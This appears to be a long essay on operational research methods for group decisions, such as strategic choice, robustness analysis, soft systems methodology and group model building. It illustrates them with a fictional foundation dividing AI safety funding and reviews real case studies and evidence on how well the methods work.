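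The strategic choice approach is less about how the world works and more about making decisions. Its originator, John Friend, wanted to help people make progress on urgent decisions without first producing a complete plan. In *the STRategic ADviser*, a manual for software that supports the method, Friend (2002) traces it to two studies of collaborative planning in Britain in the late 1960s. Hobbs (2023) describes four kinds of work that a group moves between as needed: shaping the problem, designing possible strategies, comparing them and choosing.

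To shape the problem, the group lists its "decision areas", the choices it faces, and marks which ones affect each other. It then lists the options in each. The foundation might have three:

| Decision area | Options |
|---|---|
| Research to fund first | Reducing hallucinations; studying social impact; detecting hidden objectives |
| Evaluator | An independent testing office; a contractor that developers hire |
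| Publication | Full; restricted |

The options form 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which Friend calls decision schemes. The group checks the options in pairs and rules out any incompatible pair. Here it rules out combining social-impact studies with restricted publication, because job applicants and residents of heavily policed districts must be able to check the findings. This removes two schemes, one for each evaluator, and leaves ten.

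Friend's software estimates the number by multiplying the total by the share of permitted pairs in each block. One of the six pairs of research and publication options is barred, so the answer is 12 × 5/6 = 10. This formula is less exact when prohibitions overlap. If the group also barred social-impact studies with a contractor that developers hire, the formula would give 12 × 5/6 × 5/6, or about 8.3, but the true number would be nine because one scheme breaks both rules.

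Users can also "lock" an option to see which schemes remain. Locking full publication leaves six of the ten schemes, locking restricted publication leaves four, and locking either evaluator leaves five. Friend advises against locking any option based on these counts before comparing the schemes on their merits, unless a decision is urgent and one option clearly leaves more schemes open.

A camp could abuse this step by calling something impossible when it merely dislikes it. The takeover camp might bar full publication of research on hidden objectives, which would eliminate two more schemes. Friend's software lets users record the reason for each prohibition and suspend it temporarily. Suppose the group suspends the rule about social-impact studies and asks whether residents' representatives could examine restricted findings in confidence. If the social camp accepts that, the two schemes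 excluded by the rule come back. If it refuses, the group learns that the camp objects to secrecy itself.

Friend's most distinctive idea is a classification of the doubts that hold up a decision:

- Uncertainty about the environment calls for research. The foundation doesn't know whether reducing hallucinations makes deception easier.
- Uncertainty about values calls for guidance from those with the authority to set priorities. The trustees have never said how they weigh people whom software is harming today against a small chance of catastrophe.
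- Uncertainty about related decisions calls for talks with whoever makes them. Another funder may be about to pay for independent tests anyway.

Hobbs notes that the first kind later became uncertainty about "evidence". Friend observed that people facing a hard decision tend to argue for different responses. Some want more investigation, some want clearer policy and some want a wider agenda. In the foundation's case, the takeover camp might ask for experiments, while the social camp might ask the trustees to say who the money is meant to help. The director can then see that an experiment would not answer the social camp's question.

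The classification helps less with the probability of an AI takeover. This looks like uncertainty about the environment, but two years of research won't settle it. Friend has users rate each uncertainty for tractability as well as prominence, so the group could record this one as important and hard to reduce, and make plans that allow for it.

The group finishes with a "progress package", which sets out what to decide now, what to investigate now, what to decide later and what to prepare for. The director might choose an independent evaluator now and commission a study of hallucinations and deception. She or he could wait for the results before choosing a research line, and prepare a contingency plan in case a company withdraws its models. Friend claims that the approach reduces the effort groups spend gathering information more often than it increases it. He gives no figures, and a group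 that fears an irreversible mistake may not want to reduce that effort.

### Scoring a commitment by what it leaves open

Before setting up an independent testing office, the director could use robustness analysis to find out which later options the office would rule out. Rizakou (1995), in *Scenario-Robustness Methodology*, traces the method to a 1968 article about where to build factories for consumer goods. She distinguishes a decision, which commits resources and can be reversed only by another decision, from a plan, which is a working hypothesis about future decisions. The planner should focus on getting the first decision right while keeping good options open for later ones.

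Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the score. Let S be the set of acceptable options at the end of the planning period, and Sᵢ the part of S that is compatible with first commitment dᵢ. If n counts the members of a set, then:

robustness of dᵢ = n(Sᵢ) / n(S)

Suppose the foundation could end up with any of eight portfolios after two years, and each camp accepts those that include its own line of research:

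| | Portfolio after two years | Camps that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detecting hidden objectives, by independent teams | Takeover |
| 2 | Detecting hidden objectives and reducing hallucinations | Takeover, reliability |
| 3 | Detecting hidden objectives inside AI companies, on unreleased models | Takeover |
| 4 | Independent studies of police software | Social |
| 5 | All three lines of research | All |
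| 6 | Social-impact studies and reducing hallucinations | Social, reliability |
| 7 | Independent studies of employers' software | Social |
| 8 | Reducing hallucinations inside AI companies | Reliability |

The director is considering three first commitments. Commitment A is a laboratory for detecting hidden objectives. It would cost too much to leave money for social-impact studies, so only portfolios 1, 2 and 3 would remain possible. Commitment B is the independent testing office, whose rules would forbid placing researchers inside AI companies. Portfolios 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 would remain possible. Commitment C is a research agreement with the companies. They would give access to their unreleased models, but the foundation could fund only work the companies took part in, so portfolios 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 would remain possible.

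The takeover camp accepts portfolios 1, 2, 3 and 5. Commitment A leaves three of those four, so its score for that camp is 3/4. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Camp | A: laboratory | B: testing office | C: company agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Social | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reliability | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

No camp scores higher under A than under B or C, and two camps score lower, so on this measure the foundation can drop the laboratory without loss even to the takeover camp. The camps reached this result by saying only which outcomes they could accept, and none had to change its belief about whether a takeover is likely. A map would have given them a less definite result.

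The choice between B and C remains. The social camp does better under B, the reliability camp does better under C, and the takeover camp does equally well under both. If the camps count equally, B has the higher average, 0.83 against 0.75. C would have the higher average if the reliability camp counted more than twice as much as the social camp.

Planners normally use robustness analysis to compare commitments across possible futures, not camps. Rizakou, for example, applied it to the allocation of resources for HIV and AIDS under different assumptions about new drugs. A planner who averages scores across futures is allowing for uncertainty about which one will occur, but the three camps all exist at once, so averaging their scores means deciding how much each camp matters.

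### How easily the scores change

Suppose the takeover camp concludes that methods developed on released models will not carry over to more capable ones. It now accepts only portfolio 3, research on unreleased models inside the companies. Its scores for A, B and C become 1, 0 and 1. This rules out the testing office (B) for that camp, although it previously had the best average. C now has the highest average, 0.83 against 0.58 for B. The laboratory (A) can still be dropped because C scores at least as high for every camp, although B no longer does.

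A camp that understood the arithmetic could produce this change on purpose by pretending to accept fewer portfolios than it does. The facilitator could make that harder by collecting each camp's list of acceptable portfolios before anyone sees the three commitments.

The score also gives every acceptable end state the same weight. The takeover camp might accept portfolios 1, 2, 3 and 5 but value portfolio 3 seven times as much as each of the others. A and C would then each score 9/10 for that camp and B would score 3/10. The camp would no longer be indifferent between B and C, even though it accepts the same four portfolios as before. *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis* (2017) constructs several other ways to define the score and discusses their uses.

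Even with equal weights, the score depends on how someone divides the list of end states. If the social camp splits the studies of police software into one portfolio for large cities and another for small towns, it has five acceptable end states instead of four. The company agreement still leaves two of them open, so its score for that camp falls from 2/4 to 2/5 even though the agreement is the same.

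The list of portfolios may also leave out relevant options. None of the foundation's eight portfolios includes a campaign to halt AI development, because nobody in the room wanted one, so a commitment that made such a campaign impossible would not score lower for it. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, ask how far soft OR methods help people to consider the full range of possible futures, and suggest adding scenario planning, in which a group develops several contrasting accounts of the future.

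The score also leaves out unacceptable outcomes. Rizakou measures these separately with "debility", the share of unacceptable end states that a commitment leaves open. The takeover camp rejects portfolios 4, 6, 7 and 8. The laboratory leaves none of these open, the testing office leaves three and the company agreement leaves two, so their debilities for that camp are 0, 0.75 and 0.5. The camp therefore has good reason to object when the others drop the laboratory, which keeps just as many good outcomes open and rules out all the unacceptable ones.

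Rizakou combines the two measures with a weight α between 0 and 1, chosen by the decision maker:

α × average robustness − (1 − α) × average debility

A high α suits someone willing to take risks. Averaged over the three camps as they first stood, debility is 0.67 for the testing office and 0.5 for the company agreement. The testing office then ranks higher only if α is above two-thirds, which means caring more than twice as much about keeping good outcomes as about avoiding bad ones. Many people who worry about catastrophe would choose a lower α.

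Working through the scores may help the director most by prompting changes to the commitments. Wright and colleagues mention putting "get out" clauses in contracts. If the foundation could leave the company agreement after a year with enough money unspent, all eight portfolios would remain possible and the agreement would score 1 for every camp. The companies might offer less access in return, but that would not change the score.

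Keeping the $12 million in the bank would also score 1 for every camp, as long as the foundation could still start any of the eight portfolios in time. Rosenhead's measure counts only the flexibility that a commitment leaves, so a year without research would not by itself lower the score. The social camp would point to the people harmed by software during that year. For the takeover camp, the harm from waiting depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, which the foundation would need to forecast.

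## Case reports from government and industry

In the foundation's fictional workshops, all eighteen guests attended and the facilitator knew the methods. Real projects have lost participants between sessions, depended on two part-time researchers and produced designs that failed in use. These cases come from defence research, a national census, the British National Health Service (NHS), local government and a business school. None concerned AI, and people who took part wrote most of the accounts.

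### A research institute plans its own future

The debate among alignment researchers over their field's agenda has a close parallel in Norway. In the mid-2000s, operational researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), which advises the armed forces on matters such as long-term planning and equipment, tried soft systems methodology (SSM) on themselves. In *Problem structuring methods*, Gilljam and Ljøgodt (2006) asked what FFI's operational research community had to do to fulfil its vision.

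The study belonged to GOAL, a pair of projects that ran from 2004 to 2008 and aimed to make FFI better at OR. In their final report, *Operasjonsanalyttiske metoder*, the project manager, Malerud (2009), recommends the first steps of SSM for this kind of work. The group draws a rich picture, then goes through the CATWOE checklist once for each change it wants. FFI also studied a question about money, roughly "Why is the armed forces' wallet in a mess?" Malerud found that drawing the picture could take a long time but brought out a lot of information, and that CATWOE helped people specify problems.

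A group that stops there has better-defined problems, but it hasn't yet looked for an accommodation. The FFI researchers may not have needed one, because they took their vision as given and asked how to reach it. Alignment researchers disagree about what the vision should be.

GOAL had its own conflict of purpose. Its main aim was to increase competence across the institute, which called for breadth, but FFI had classed it as basic research and expected publications. The managers chose breadth and practical applications over depth. They then had trouble getting the work into international journals and presented it at conferences instead.

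Malerud concedes that GOAL had only a modest direct influence on the methods other FFI projects chose, but credits it with making colleagues more aware of the range of methods and of the value of structuring a problem before analysing it. He adds that the benefits should be judged over a longer period. That may be true, but it is hard to check, and the leader of a disappointing project would probably make the same claim.

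His practical advice is more useful. Participants should know the situation and the method before they meet, and decision makers and other stakeholders should be involved from the start. The facilitator has to balance making progress with letting people contribute freely, and should also offer suggestions, for example to get a session going. In a dispute like the foundation's, a facilitator who suggested discussing hidden objectives first would appear to be taking a side, though offering suggestions seems harmless among colleagues.

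### A model that could not answer the question

About a year after Malerud's report, FFI began a study that went against much of this advice. *When we understand that slide, we'll have won the war* (Fridheim and Eggereide, 2013) gives an unusually frank account of the study's failure. The title comes from a remark by General Stanley McChrystal, then commander of NATO's forces in Afghanistan, about a tangled causal diagram of the conflict. Some people saw the diagram as a useful reminder that war involves more than killing the opponent, while others saw it as a vain attempt to predict the unpredictable. The FFI researchers heard similar comments about their own.

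The study was meant to find out which kinds of land forces Norway should send on peace and stabilisation operations, as part of a project advising the heads of the army and the Home Guard. It was also a test of MARVEL, a modelling tool from the Dutch research organisation TNO. With MARVEL, a group draws a causal loop diagram that leads from things the client can change to things the client cares about. The group then gives every arrow a strength and a speed, and the computer shows roughly how a change would spread. This takes less data than a full simulation.

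People disagreed about what would count as success. Winning battles was clearly not enough, and other possible measures included popular support for the government, economic development and whether local people felt safe. Fridheim and Eggereide mention a more cynical view, that Norway succeeds if it can offer its allies relevant forces at all. On that view, events in Afghanistan hardly matter to the choice of forces. A group using SSM could have written separate root definitions for helping Afghans and for being a good ally, whereas a MARVEL model needs goals that the group has already agreed on.

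The researchers chose Afghanistan as their case because FFI had data on it, although Norway was already reducing its forces there and the next operation might be quite different. They held workshops in July 2010, October 2010 and February 2011. At the first, experts listed ten things that mattered to the security of people in Faryab, the province where about 350 Norwegian soldiers were based. The list included education, markets, basic services and a functioning state. They settled on "perceived security" as the goal because soldiers could affect it most directly. This made the model manageable, but it meant that the study's definition of success depended on what soldiers could do.

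The researchers next had to represent a military force as a number between 0 and 1. They used the number for the balance between two tasks, fighting insurgents and supporting local security forces. Giving each unit its own number could have cluttered the diagram, and scoring each force against the best one available would have shown only that the best force was best. If a different balance improved security, the researchers would work out afterwards which soldiers it required.

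When they ran the model, even radically different balances had little effect on how safe people felt. They stopped work before the model was finished.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit of effort spent on fighting raises perceived security by a, and a unit spent on training local forces raises it by b. Moving an amount s from fighting to training then changes security by:

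s × (b − a)

If the experts can't agree which task works better and compromise by assigning equal values, the result is zero however large s is. This can be mistaken for a finding that the soldiers' tasks don't matter, when it only reflects the experts' disagreement. Fridheim and Eggereide suspect a related fault in their own model. Its strong core was the struggle between insurgents and local forces, where a few dominant variables probably cancelled each other out.

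Several of the causes lay in how FFI ran the study. Months passed between workshops, and some experts attended only one or two. The moderators had never run a MARVEL session. Participants struggled to remember all the definitions and settings, so the researchers filled in part of the model themselves afterwards, which they admit "somewhat defeats the purpose" of working as a group. The researchers had also decided not to invite outside experts while they were learning the tool. FFI had no specialists in humanitarian work or economic development, so the study lacked expertise on much of what participants had listed as important.

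A better-run study would have avoided these problems, but probably not the main one. For most of the arrows, the researchers found that they could easily argue for influence in either direction. The forces Norway could have sent were also much alike, since they all came from the same small army, and many other organisations were affecting security in Faryab. Fridheim and Eggereide doubt that MARVEL is inherently flawed, though they allow that the problem may have been too complex for it. They also ask whether anyone could have answered the question, and I would put most of the blame on the question itself.

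The workshops were more useful for understanding the problem than for solving it. Discussions moved quickly from generalities to specifics, and experts from different disciplines learned from one another. Fridheim and Eggereide would still use MARVEL for that first stage.

A foundation that tried to calculate how far $12 million would reduce the chance of an AI takeover would face the same difficulties. Its contribution would be small, the outcome would be distant, and many other organisations would also affect it. Its experts might disagree about whether a line of research raises or lowers the chance of a takeover. The foundation could choose a nearer goal, such as increasing the share of planted objectives that testers find, but it would then have to show that meeting this goal makes a takeover less likely.

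### The people missing from the 1980 census

In the United States, experts and politicians disagreed about whether to adjust the 1980 census for the people it had missed. It had missed 1 to 2 per cent of the population, depending on how many illegal immigrants there were, down from more than 4 per cent in 1950. But the census had persistently missed a larger share of black residents than of the population as a whole. Census counts help to determine seats in Congress and the distribution of federal money, so a technical decision about estimates would benefit some people and disadvantage others.

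Vincent Barabba, the bureau's director, worked on the question with Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff, two of the developers of strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST). In *Policy as Argument*, the three of them treat a policy as the outcome of a complex process of argument. They use a format from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which separates a claim from the data behind it, the "warrant" that connects the two, and the rebuttals that would defeat it. An argument for adjustment might look like this:

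- Claim: the bureau should adjust the counts.
- Data: the census misses black residents more often than others.
- Warrant: places should not lose seats or money because the census missed their residents.
- Rebuttal: the estimates of missing people may be less accurate than the original counts.

Setting out the parts this way lets people see where an argument has a gap or contradicts itself. Mitroff, Mason and Barabba add a measure of plausibility, which they use to locate the weakest links. Someone who accepts the warrant above but doubts the estimates can then ask for better estimates without arguing about fairness.

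An outside check of their census model followed in *The Logic of Policy as Argument*, which recasts it in Boolean logic, where every statement is either true or false. It finds an error in how the model was put together but confirms the end result, that the model is a contradiction. In other words, its statements can't all be true. A small invented example shows what this means. Let A stand for "the bureau should adjust" and E for "the bureau can estimate the missing people reliably". Suppose the parties between them assert:

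1. A
2. A → E (the bureau should adjust only if it can estimate reliably)
3. not E

The first two statements imply E, which contradicts the third, so at least one of the three must be rejected. Logic doesn't determine which. A civil rights group might reject the second and accept a rough correction, while a statistician might reject the first.

The analysis did not end the dispute. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans Take Leave of Census in Counting Dispute* urged Congress to overrule the administration and require a correction based on a follow-up survey of some 300,000 households. At the end of 2000, PRB (2000), a population research organisation, still called adjustment a "historic step". The bureau planned to correct its new census, but Congress had doubts and required it to release uncorrected figures too. Publishing both sets was a kind of accommodation, but anyone using the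 census still had to choose one.

It would be unfair to blame the method for twenty more years of argument, because the House of Representatives has a fixed number of seats. One state's gain is another's loss, however clear the argument is. The case shows that a good map of an argument may achieve little when the parties' interests conflict. AI companies and their critics could similarly agree on every step of an argument about a safety test and still fight over whether to require it, because a delay would cost the companies money.

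The choice of convener also mattered. In *Oral History—Vincent P. Barabba*, a 1989 Census Bureau interview, Barabba describes his earlier research for Republican election campaigns, including Ronald Reagan's first. When President Nixon nominated him to run the bureau in 1973, the American Statistical Association and several other professional bodies opposed him. Barabba attributes their opposition partly to misinformation and paranoia about Nixon. He led the bureau until 1976 and returned in 1979 under a Democratic president, so he had evidently earned some trust across parties. Still, an AI company that convened a workshop on alignment could expect similar opposition from researchers who distrust its motives.

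Barabba is also one of the main sources of evidence for the method's value. In *A Critical Application*, Barabba and Mitroff (2014) return to the census decision to demonstrate their tools. Outsiders did the Boolean analysis, but it tested the model's logic, not whether the model helped anyone decide.

### Health service projects that stalled or delivered

In part of the NHS's South and West region, analysts used an approach based on SSM to help design an information system for people who provided care in the community. The implementation appeared to fail even though the problem structuring appeared to succeed. Both can be true because a group may agree on what a system should do when its organisation is unable or unwilling to use it.

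A later examination of the case found that the literature on soft OR offered few criteria for judging such a project. Writers were unclear about who the "users" were and did not distinguish successful structuring from successful implementation. The users of an information system might be the managers who ordered it or the nurses who had to type in the records, and a workshop could satisfy the managers but lead to a system that the nurses avoided.

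Separating structuring from implementation makes it easier to locate a fault. If a system doesn't suit nurses' work because the workshop left them out, the structuring was poor, whereas if the health authority runs out of money, the fault lies in the setting. But in this case the criteria came after the project, and anyone who separates the two afterwards can do so in a way that protects the method. SSM is supposed to lead to changes that are feasible for the people concerned, so a design that nobody can implement counts against the structuring as well, unless the cause was something the group could not have foreseen.

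*Beyond Checkland & Scholes* rejects Checkland and Scholes's view that nobody can decide whether SSM works. It argues that observers and participants can tell competent use from incompetent use, and that Checkland and Scholes's own criteria of efficacy, efficiency and effectiveness offer a way to do so. The objection is convincing but limited. It is easy to see that FFI's moderators lacked practice with MARVEL, for instance, but much harder to tell whether practised moderators would have produced an answer.

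Another NHS project had a more tangible result. In the 1990s, the government reorganised the service so that hospitals provided care under contracts. Family doctors (GPs) largely determine how much work hospitals do and what it costs, because they decide which patients to refer. *Developing GP monitoring systems guided by a soft systems approach* (1995) describes how researchers studying these contracts adapted SSM to look for improvements, and ended up developing systems that let hospitals monitor GPs' demands on them.

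Research on NHS contracts also resembled alignment research in drawing on several disciplines. One team had little experience of working across disciplines and found little guidance on it, so its members used concepts from SSM to fit their perspectives together. An economist and a specialist in neural networks who want to study AI companies' incentives might find the same approach useful. But the monitoring systems served the hospitals, and a GP or a patient might have wanted something else from the research.

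Gillies and Patel (2009) report in *IT and the NHS* that critics of the National Programme for IT, a larger NHS computing project, complained that it had failed to engage clinicians. Gillies and Patel used SSM to examine different views of electronic systems in one mental health trust. Because they used it for analysis, the case is stronger evidence that SSM can bring out differences between groups than that it can reconcile them. The same complaint would apply to an AI safeguard that a developer designed without asking the people who had to operate it.

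### A borough's budget and a business school's revenue

The committee on teenage pregnancy in Newham, whose merged causal map had nine themes, faced the problem most like the foundation's, which is how to divide money among rival projects. After the mapping, it used decision conferencing, in which a group scores its options and discusses the trade-offs with the help of a model. Rouwette and Franco report that the options included clinical services, sex and relationship education, and support for parents. The group compared the projects' costs with their expected benefits, removed the whole area of youth projects, and adjusted the rest. One of the resulting portfolios fitted a budget of £253,000.

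The model looks for portfolios on the "efficient frontier", meaning that no other combination offers more benefit for the same cost or less. Suppose there were only three projects:

| Project | Cost | Benefit score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | £100,000 | 50 |
| School lessons | £150,000 | 60 |
| Parents' groups | £200,000 | 70 |

With £253,000, the committee could afford any one project, or the clinic and the lessons together, which cost £250,000 and score 110. The parents' groups have the highest single score, 70, but would use up most of the money.

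This arithmetic works only if a point of benefit means the same thing for every project. The Newham committee could try to score projects this way because its members all wanted fewer teenage pregnancies. The foundation's three camps have no common measure. They would first have to decide how many points to give a method for detecting hidden objectives and how many to give a fairer hiring system, which is most of what they disagree about.

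A common measure was even easier to find at Sioo, a Dutch management school. Rouwette and Franco describe two group model building sessions there on the school's business model. The group started with revenue from 2013 to 2018, which participants could look up even if they had different theories about it. They also looked at how open courses differed from those for a single organisation.

Participants at the municipality of Nijmegen developed four long-term scenarios and examined how the city's policies would fare in each, a procedure called wind tunnelling. It resembles robustness analysis, and people can do it together even if they disagree about which future is likely.

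None of these cases shows whether the workshops improved results. Even if teenage pregnancies in Newham had fallen sharply, schools, clinics and national policy might have contributed to the fall. The workshop's effect is also unclear at the multinational whose managers typed their ideas into a shared map, because managers can like a strategy that loses money.

### Conditions for a useful result

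Some conditions recur in the more successful cases and are missing from the failures:

- **A decision that the group can influence.** The Newham committee had a budget to divide. FFI's modellers were studying an operation that Norway was already scaling down.
- **A broadly shared purpose.** Newham wanted fewer teenage pregnancies and Sioo wanted a sound business. In the census dispute, a gain for one side was a loss for the other.
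- **The people who will have to act on the result.** The national computing programme drew criticism for leaving clinicians out. FFI's modelling workshops had nobody from the humanitarian organisations working in Afghanistan.
- **A stable group and a short timetable.** FFI's researchers needed time before each workshop to remember where they had left off, and new participants slowed them further.
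- **A facilitator who knows the method.** Malerud found that even at FFI, people often used software for comparing options without understanding the method behind it.

The facilitator's contribution is hard to isolate. When the facilitator also chose the method, a good result could be due to the facilitator or to the method. Dickinson studied the facilitator's contribution in *An analysis of the role of soft systems methodology*, applying SSM experimentally in two English health authorities. Herefordshire was designing a care pathway for stroke patients, and Sandwell was working on how it managed information.

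Organisations can also lose these conditions halfway through. *Towards an improved collaboration model for the national healthcare system* argues that managing a shared health system requires all stakeholders to commit to an agreed agenda, and that reorganisations and funding changes have frustrated their efforts to cooperate. Managers may also reject the methods. Charlton (2022), who studied four interventions in four organisations, notes that systemic methods have made little progress in mainstream management after nearly fifty years of development.

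The second condition weakens the case for using these methods in deep disputes. The groups that got a usable result already agreed on a good deal and mostly disagreed about means. Their cases give little support to the claim that the methods succeed when people disagree about ends, though there are too few of them to show that the methods fail.

### Practitioners as their own judges

The people who run these projects usually also write them up, and they have reasons to report success. Consultants want more clients, and academics want to show that a method works. Reviews of research on participative methods suggest that most claims of success or failure rest only on the researchers' personal reflections. Experienced practitioners may well judge their own work soundly, but readers can't tell when they do.

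Selective publication can distort the record even if every report is honest. Suppose practitioners run 100 projects and half succeed. If they publish half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, readers will see 25 successes and 5 failures, an apparent success rate of 83 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportions for PSMs, so a foundation can't use the published cases to estimate how likely its own workshop is to succeed.

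The quality of the reports is also a problem. *Problem structuring research and practice for the next decade*, which is sympathetic to the field, criticizes journals for publishing cases that are not theoretically or analytically sound. Some borrow a single tool, such as the rich picture, and ignore the reasoning behind the method. The success of such a project is doubtful evidence for SSM, and a defender can dismiss its failure by saying that it wasn't really SSM.

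Hindsight also affects the list of conditions. Fridheim and Eggereide looked for faults in their study because it had failed, and they found months of delay and a changing group of experts. If the model had produced a clear answer, they might have mentioned the same facts in passing, or praised the range of people who took part. To test whether a stable group matters, someone would have to record attendance in successful projects as carefully as in failed ones.

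Fridheim and Eggereide say they published because they had learned a lot from the failure. TNO had also let FFI test MARVEL on condition that it report back. A foundation's contract with a facilitator could similarly require a public report whatever the outcome, and set the measures of success before the first workshop.

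## Comparisons across many cases

A foundation that can't rely on one practitioner's account might learn more from a hundred, because a single lucky project or gifted facilitator would matter less. But pooling reports doesn't correct problems that affect most of them, such as practitioners' reluctance to publish their failures.

### Counting applications

The simplest comparison is a list. Mingers and Rosenhead (2004), in *Problem structuring methods in action*, drew on case studies and surveys of applications to describe how people use PSMs. A more recent review counts the published papers. Gomes Júnior and Schramm (2021), in *Problem Structuring Methods: A Review of Advances Over the Last Decade*, searched the Web of Science database for papers published between 2010 and February 2020. They found 322, including 212 case studies:

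| Field | Case studies |
|---|---|
| Business management | 67 |
| Environmental management | 36 |
| Healthcare | 32 |
| Social issues | 30 |
| Other | 47 |

Under "other", they list only one paper on conflicts over science and technology, the heading closest to the alignment dispute.

SSM was the most popular method, appearing in 44 of the business cases and most of the healthcare ones. The search terms partly explain its lead over some other methods. Besides the general term "problem structuring method", Gomes Júnior and Schramm searched for only three methods by name: SSM, the strategic choice approach, and strategic options development and analysis. They would have missed a paper that described its method only as "group model building".

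Gomes Júnior and Schramm conclude that PSMs are "powerful tools", but say they did not evaluate how well the methods performed or how good the studies were. Their count shows that researchers keep using the methods and writing about them, but popularity may have little to do with results. They suggest that SSM attracts users because it makes few demands, and warn that its results are questionable without a very experienced analyst. Authors in England contributed to 117 of the papers and authors in the United States to only 37, though American organisations presumably have just as many disputed problems. Kogetsidis (2025), in *Dealing with complexity*, reviewed 15 years of published applications and found that the gap in recognition between Europe and the United States persists.

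Surveys of users provide a little more information than counts do. *The value paradox of Problem Structuring Methods*, by Tully, White and Yearworth, reports that in 2011 John Mingers summarised three surveys of participants or practitioners and found the responses overwhelmingly positive. He defined success as agreement among the users that they should take particular courses of action, so agreement on a bad plan would also count as success. Tully and colleagues also describe a review of 30 projects that mixed OR methods, 24 of which included a recognised PSM. Most of the papers included little about what the client had gained. A few mentioned drawbacks, mainly cost, time and uncertainty about the outcome.

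### What 107 projects reported

Researchers have studied group model building more closely than the other methods. *Group model building effectiveness* (Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, 2002) pooled 107 cases. *Group Model Building Wins* (Dwyer and Stave, 2008) reports that 88 per cent of these had positive results.

An earlier version of the review, *Group Model Building*, covers 81 cases and explains how the reviewers worked. They looked for outcomes at four levels:

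| Level | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Individual | Reaction to the project, insight, commitment, changed behaviour |
| Group | Communication, a common language, consensus |
| Organisation | Changes in how it works, and the results of those changes |
| Method | Further use, efficiency |

If a report didn't mention an outcome, the reviewers left the entry blank. They recorded "no system changes" only when an author said so. This was a reasonable way to treat incomplete reports, but it makes any success rate hard to interpret. Suppose there are reports on 80 projects, of which 30 describe a change in the organisation, two say there was none and 48 don't mention it. The success rate is 94 per cent among projects with a reported outcome (30/32), but 38 per cent among all projects (30/80). In the actual review, measurable changes in the organisation were reported in 33 of the 81 cases, and results of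 such changes in 19.

More than three-quarters of the studies relied largely on what clients said, individually or in group discussions. Rouwette and colleagues acknowledge that few reports were negative, and that a client and a consultant may both play down a failure in order to save face. In 11 cases, a client co-authored the report. The reviewers count this as a check on the consultant, though both would also want to save face.

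People are also poor judges of their own learning. Fokkinga, Bleijenbergh and Vennix, in *Group model building evaluation in single cases*, cite research showing that participants' appreciation of an intervention has no correlation with its outcomes. They tried a more objective measure on a team studying why few women held senior posts at a Dutch university. Five researchers built a model together, and four colleagues who did not take part served as a comparison group. Before and after, everyone wrote down the problem, its causes, its effects and three possible solutions. Two of the study's authors turned the answers into causal diagrams and compared them:

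| Average per person | Model builders, before → after | Others, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Variables mentioned | 16 → 25 | 11 → 14 |
| Variables that also appear in the group's model | 0.8 → 2 | 1.25 → 1 |
| Feedback loops | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.75 |

The model builders gained nine variables each, and the others gained three. The groups were tiny and the builders knew more to begin with, so this is weak evidence that building the model taught them more. But on average, only two of a builder's 25 variables matched the model they had just built together. The builders also described no more feedback loops than before, although finding such loops is the main purpose of the method. Alignment researchers might similarly leave a workshop with more to say about the problem but no shared view of it.

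Even real insight may not lead to action. Rouwette and Vennix, in *Process and outcomes of modeling*, explain this with a theory from social psychology, the theory of planned behaviour. Whether people intend to do something depends on their attitude to it, on whether they think others approve and on whether they feel able to do it. Their attitude is a sum over the outcomes they expect:

attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

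Here b is how likely a person thinks an outcome is, and e is how good or bad it would be. For example, a researcher considering joint tests of AI models might see a 0.8 chance of finding serious faults, worth +5 to her, and a 0.5 chance of a long delay, worth −4. Her attitude is 4 − 2 = 2. If a workshop persuades her that the chance of a long delay is only 0.2, her attitude rises to 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. But she may still do nothing if her employer disapproves or she can't get access to the models.

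Rouwette tested this account on five projects, using questionnaires before and after each one. According to Fokkinga and colleagues' summary of the results, group model building could change participants' attitudes but increased their commitment only under certain conditions.

The evidence has grown since the 2002 review. In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) count at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments, field experiments and before-and-after measurements. They ask what the method achieves, when people should use it and how they could improve it. They also want future research to include more studies of several cases at once, more work in real organisations and more objective measures to supplement surveys. Doing all of this together will be hard because real organisations differ in many ways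 and have little time for tests.

There is also some evidence on whether the effects last. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2014), in *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building*, studied participants in workshops where delayed evaluations suggested a lasting change in how people understood the problem. Because they chose workshops that seemed to have worked, their study can help explain such changes but can't show how common they are. In *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement*, Scott (2017) cites recent evidence that the method helps groups reach lasting agreements. This would matter to the alignment foundation, whose shared office would have to survive long after the workshop.

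### What the clients said

In *Clients' opinions on group model-building*, Akkermans and Vennix (1997) interviewed about 80 per cent of the participants in six commercial projects, whose subjects ranged from newspaper distribution to bank branches. They scored each project on qualities such as communication and commitment, then checked whether these qualities rose and fell together, as expected from the textbooks.

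Akkermans had been the consultant on all six projects. He and Vennix call consultants "suspect sources" on what clients think. As a precaution, they had an assistant cross-check the coding and sent the interviewees the conclusions for comment. Many interviewees were overwhelmed by the amount of material and replied only in general terms.

Five of the projects went fairly well and one was a clear failure. Of 11 textbook claims, only three held in all six projects:

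| Held in all six | Held in four or five | Did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the model leads to commitment | Thorough analysis gives people confidence | Support from top managers increases involvement |
| Good communication leads to consensus | Simulation leads to insight | Larger groups work more slowly |
| Skilled facilitation keeps a group focused | Involvement leads to insight | Knowing the method beforehand improves communication |
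| | | Involvement makes the model more complete |
| | | Involvement gives people a sense of ownership |

The failure of the last claim is the most surprising, because that claim is a main reason for building models in groups. Akkermans and Vennix had measured involvement mostly by attendance. In the failed project, the chief executive had forced everyone to attend, and the participants felt no ownership of the result. Across the six projects, participants felt more ownership where communication was better. If a foundation made its grants conditional on attending a workshop, attendance could be high and the participants could still feel no ownership of the model.

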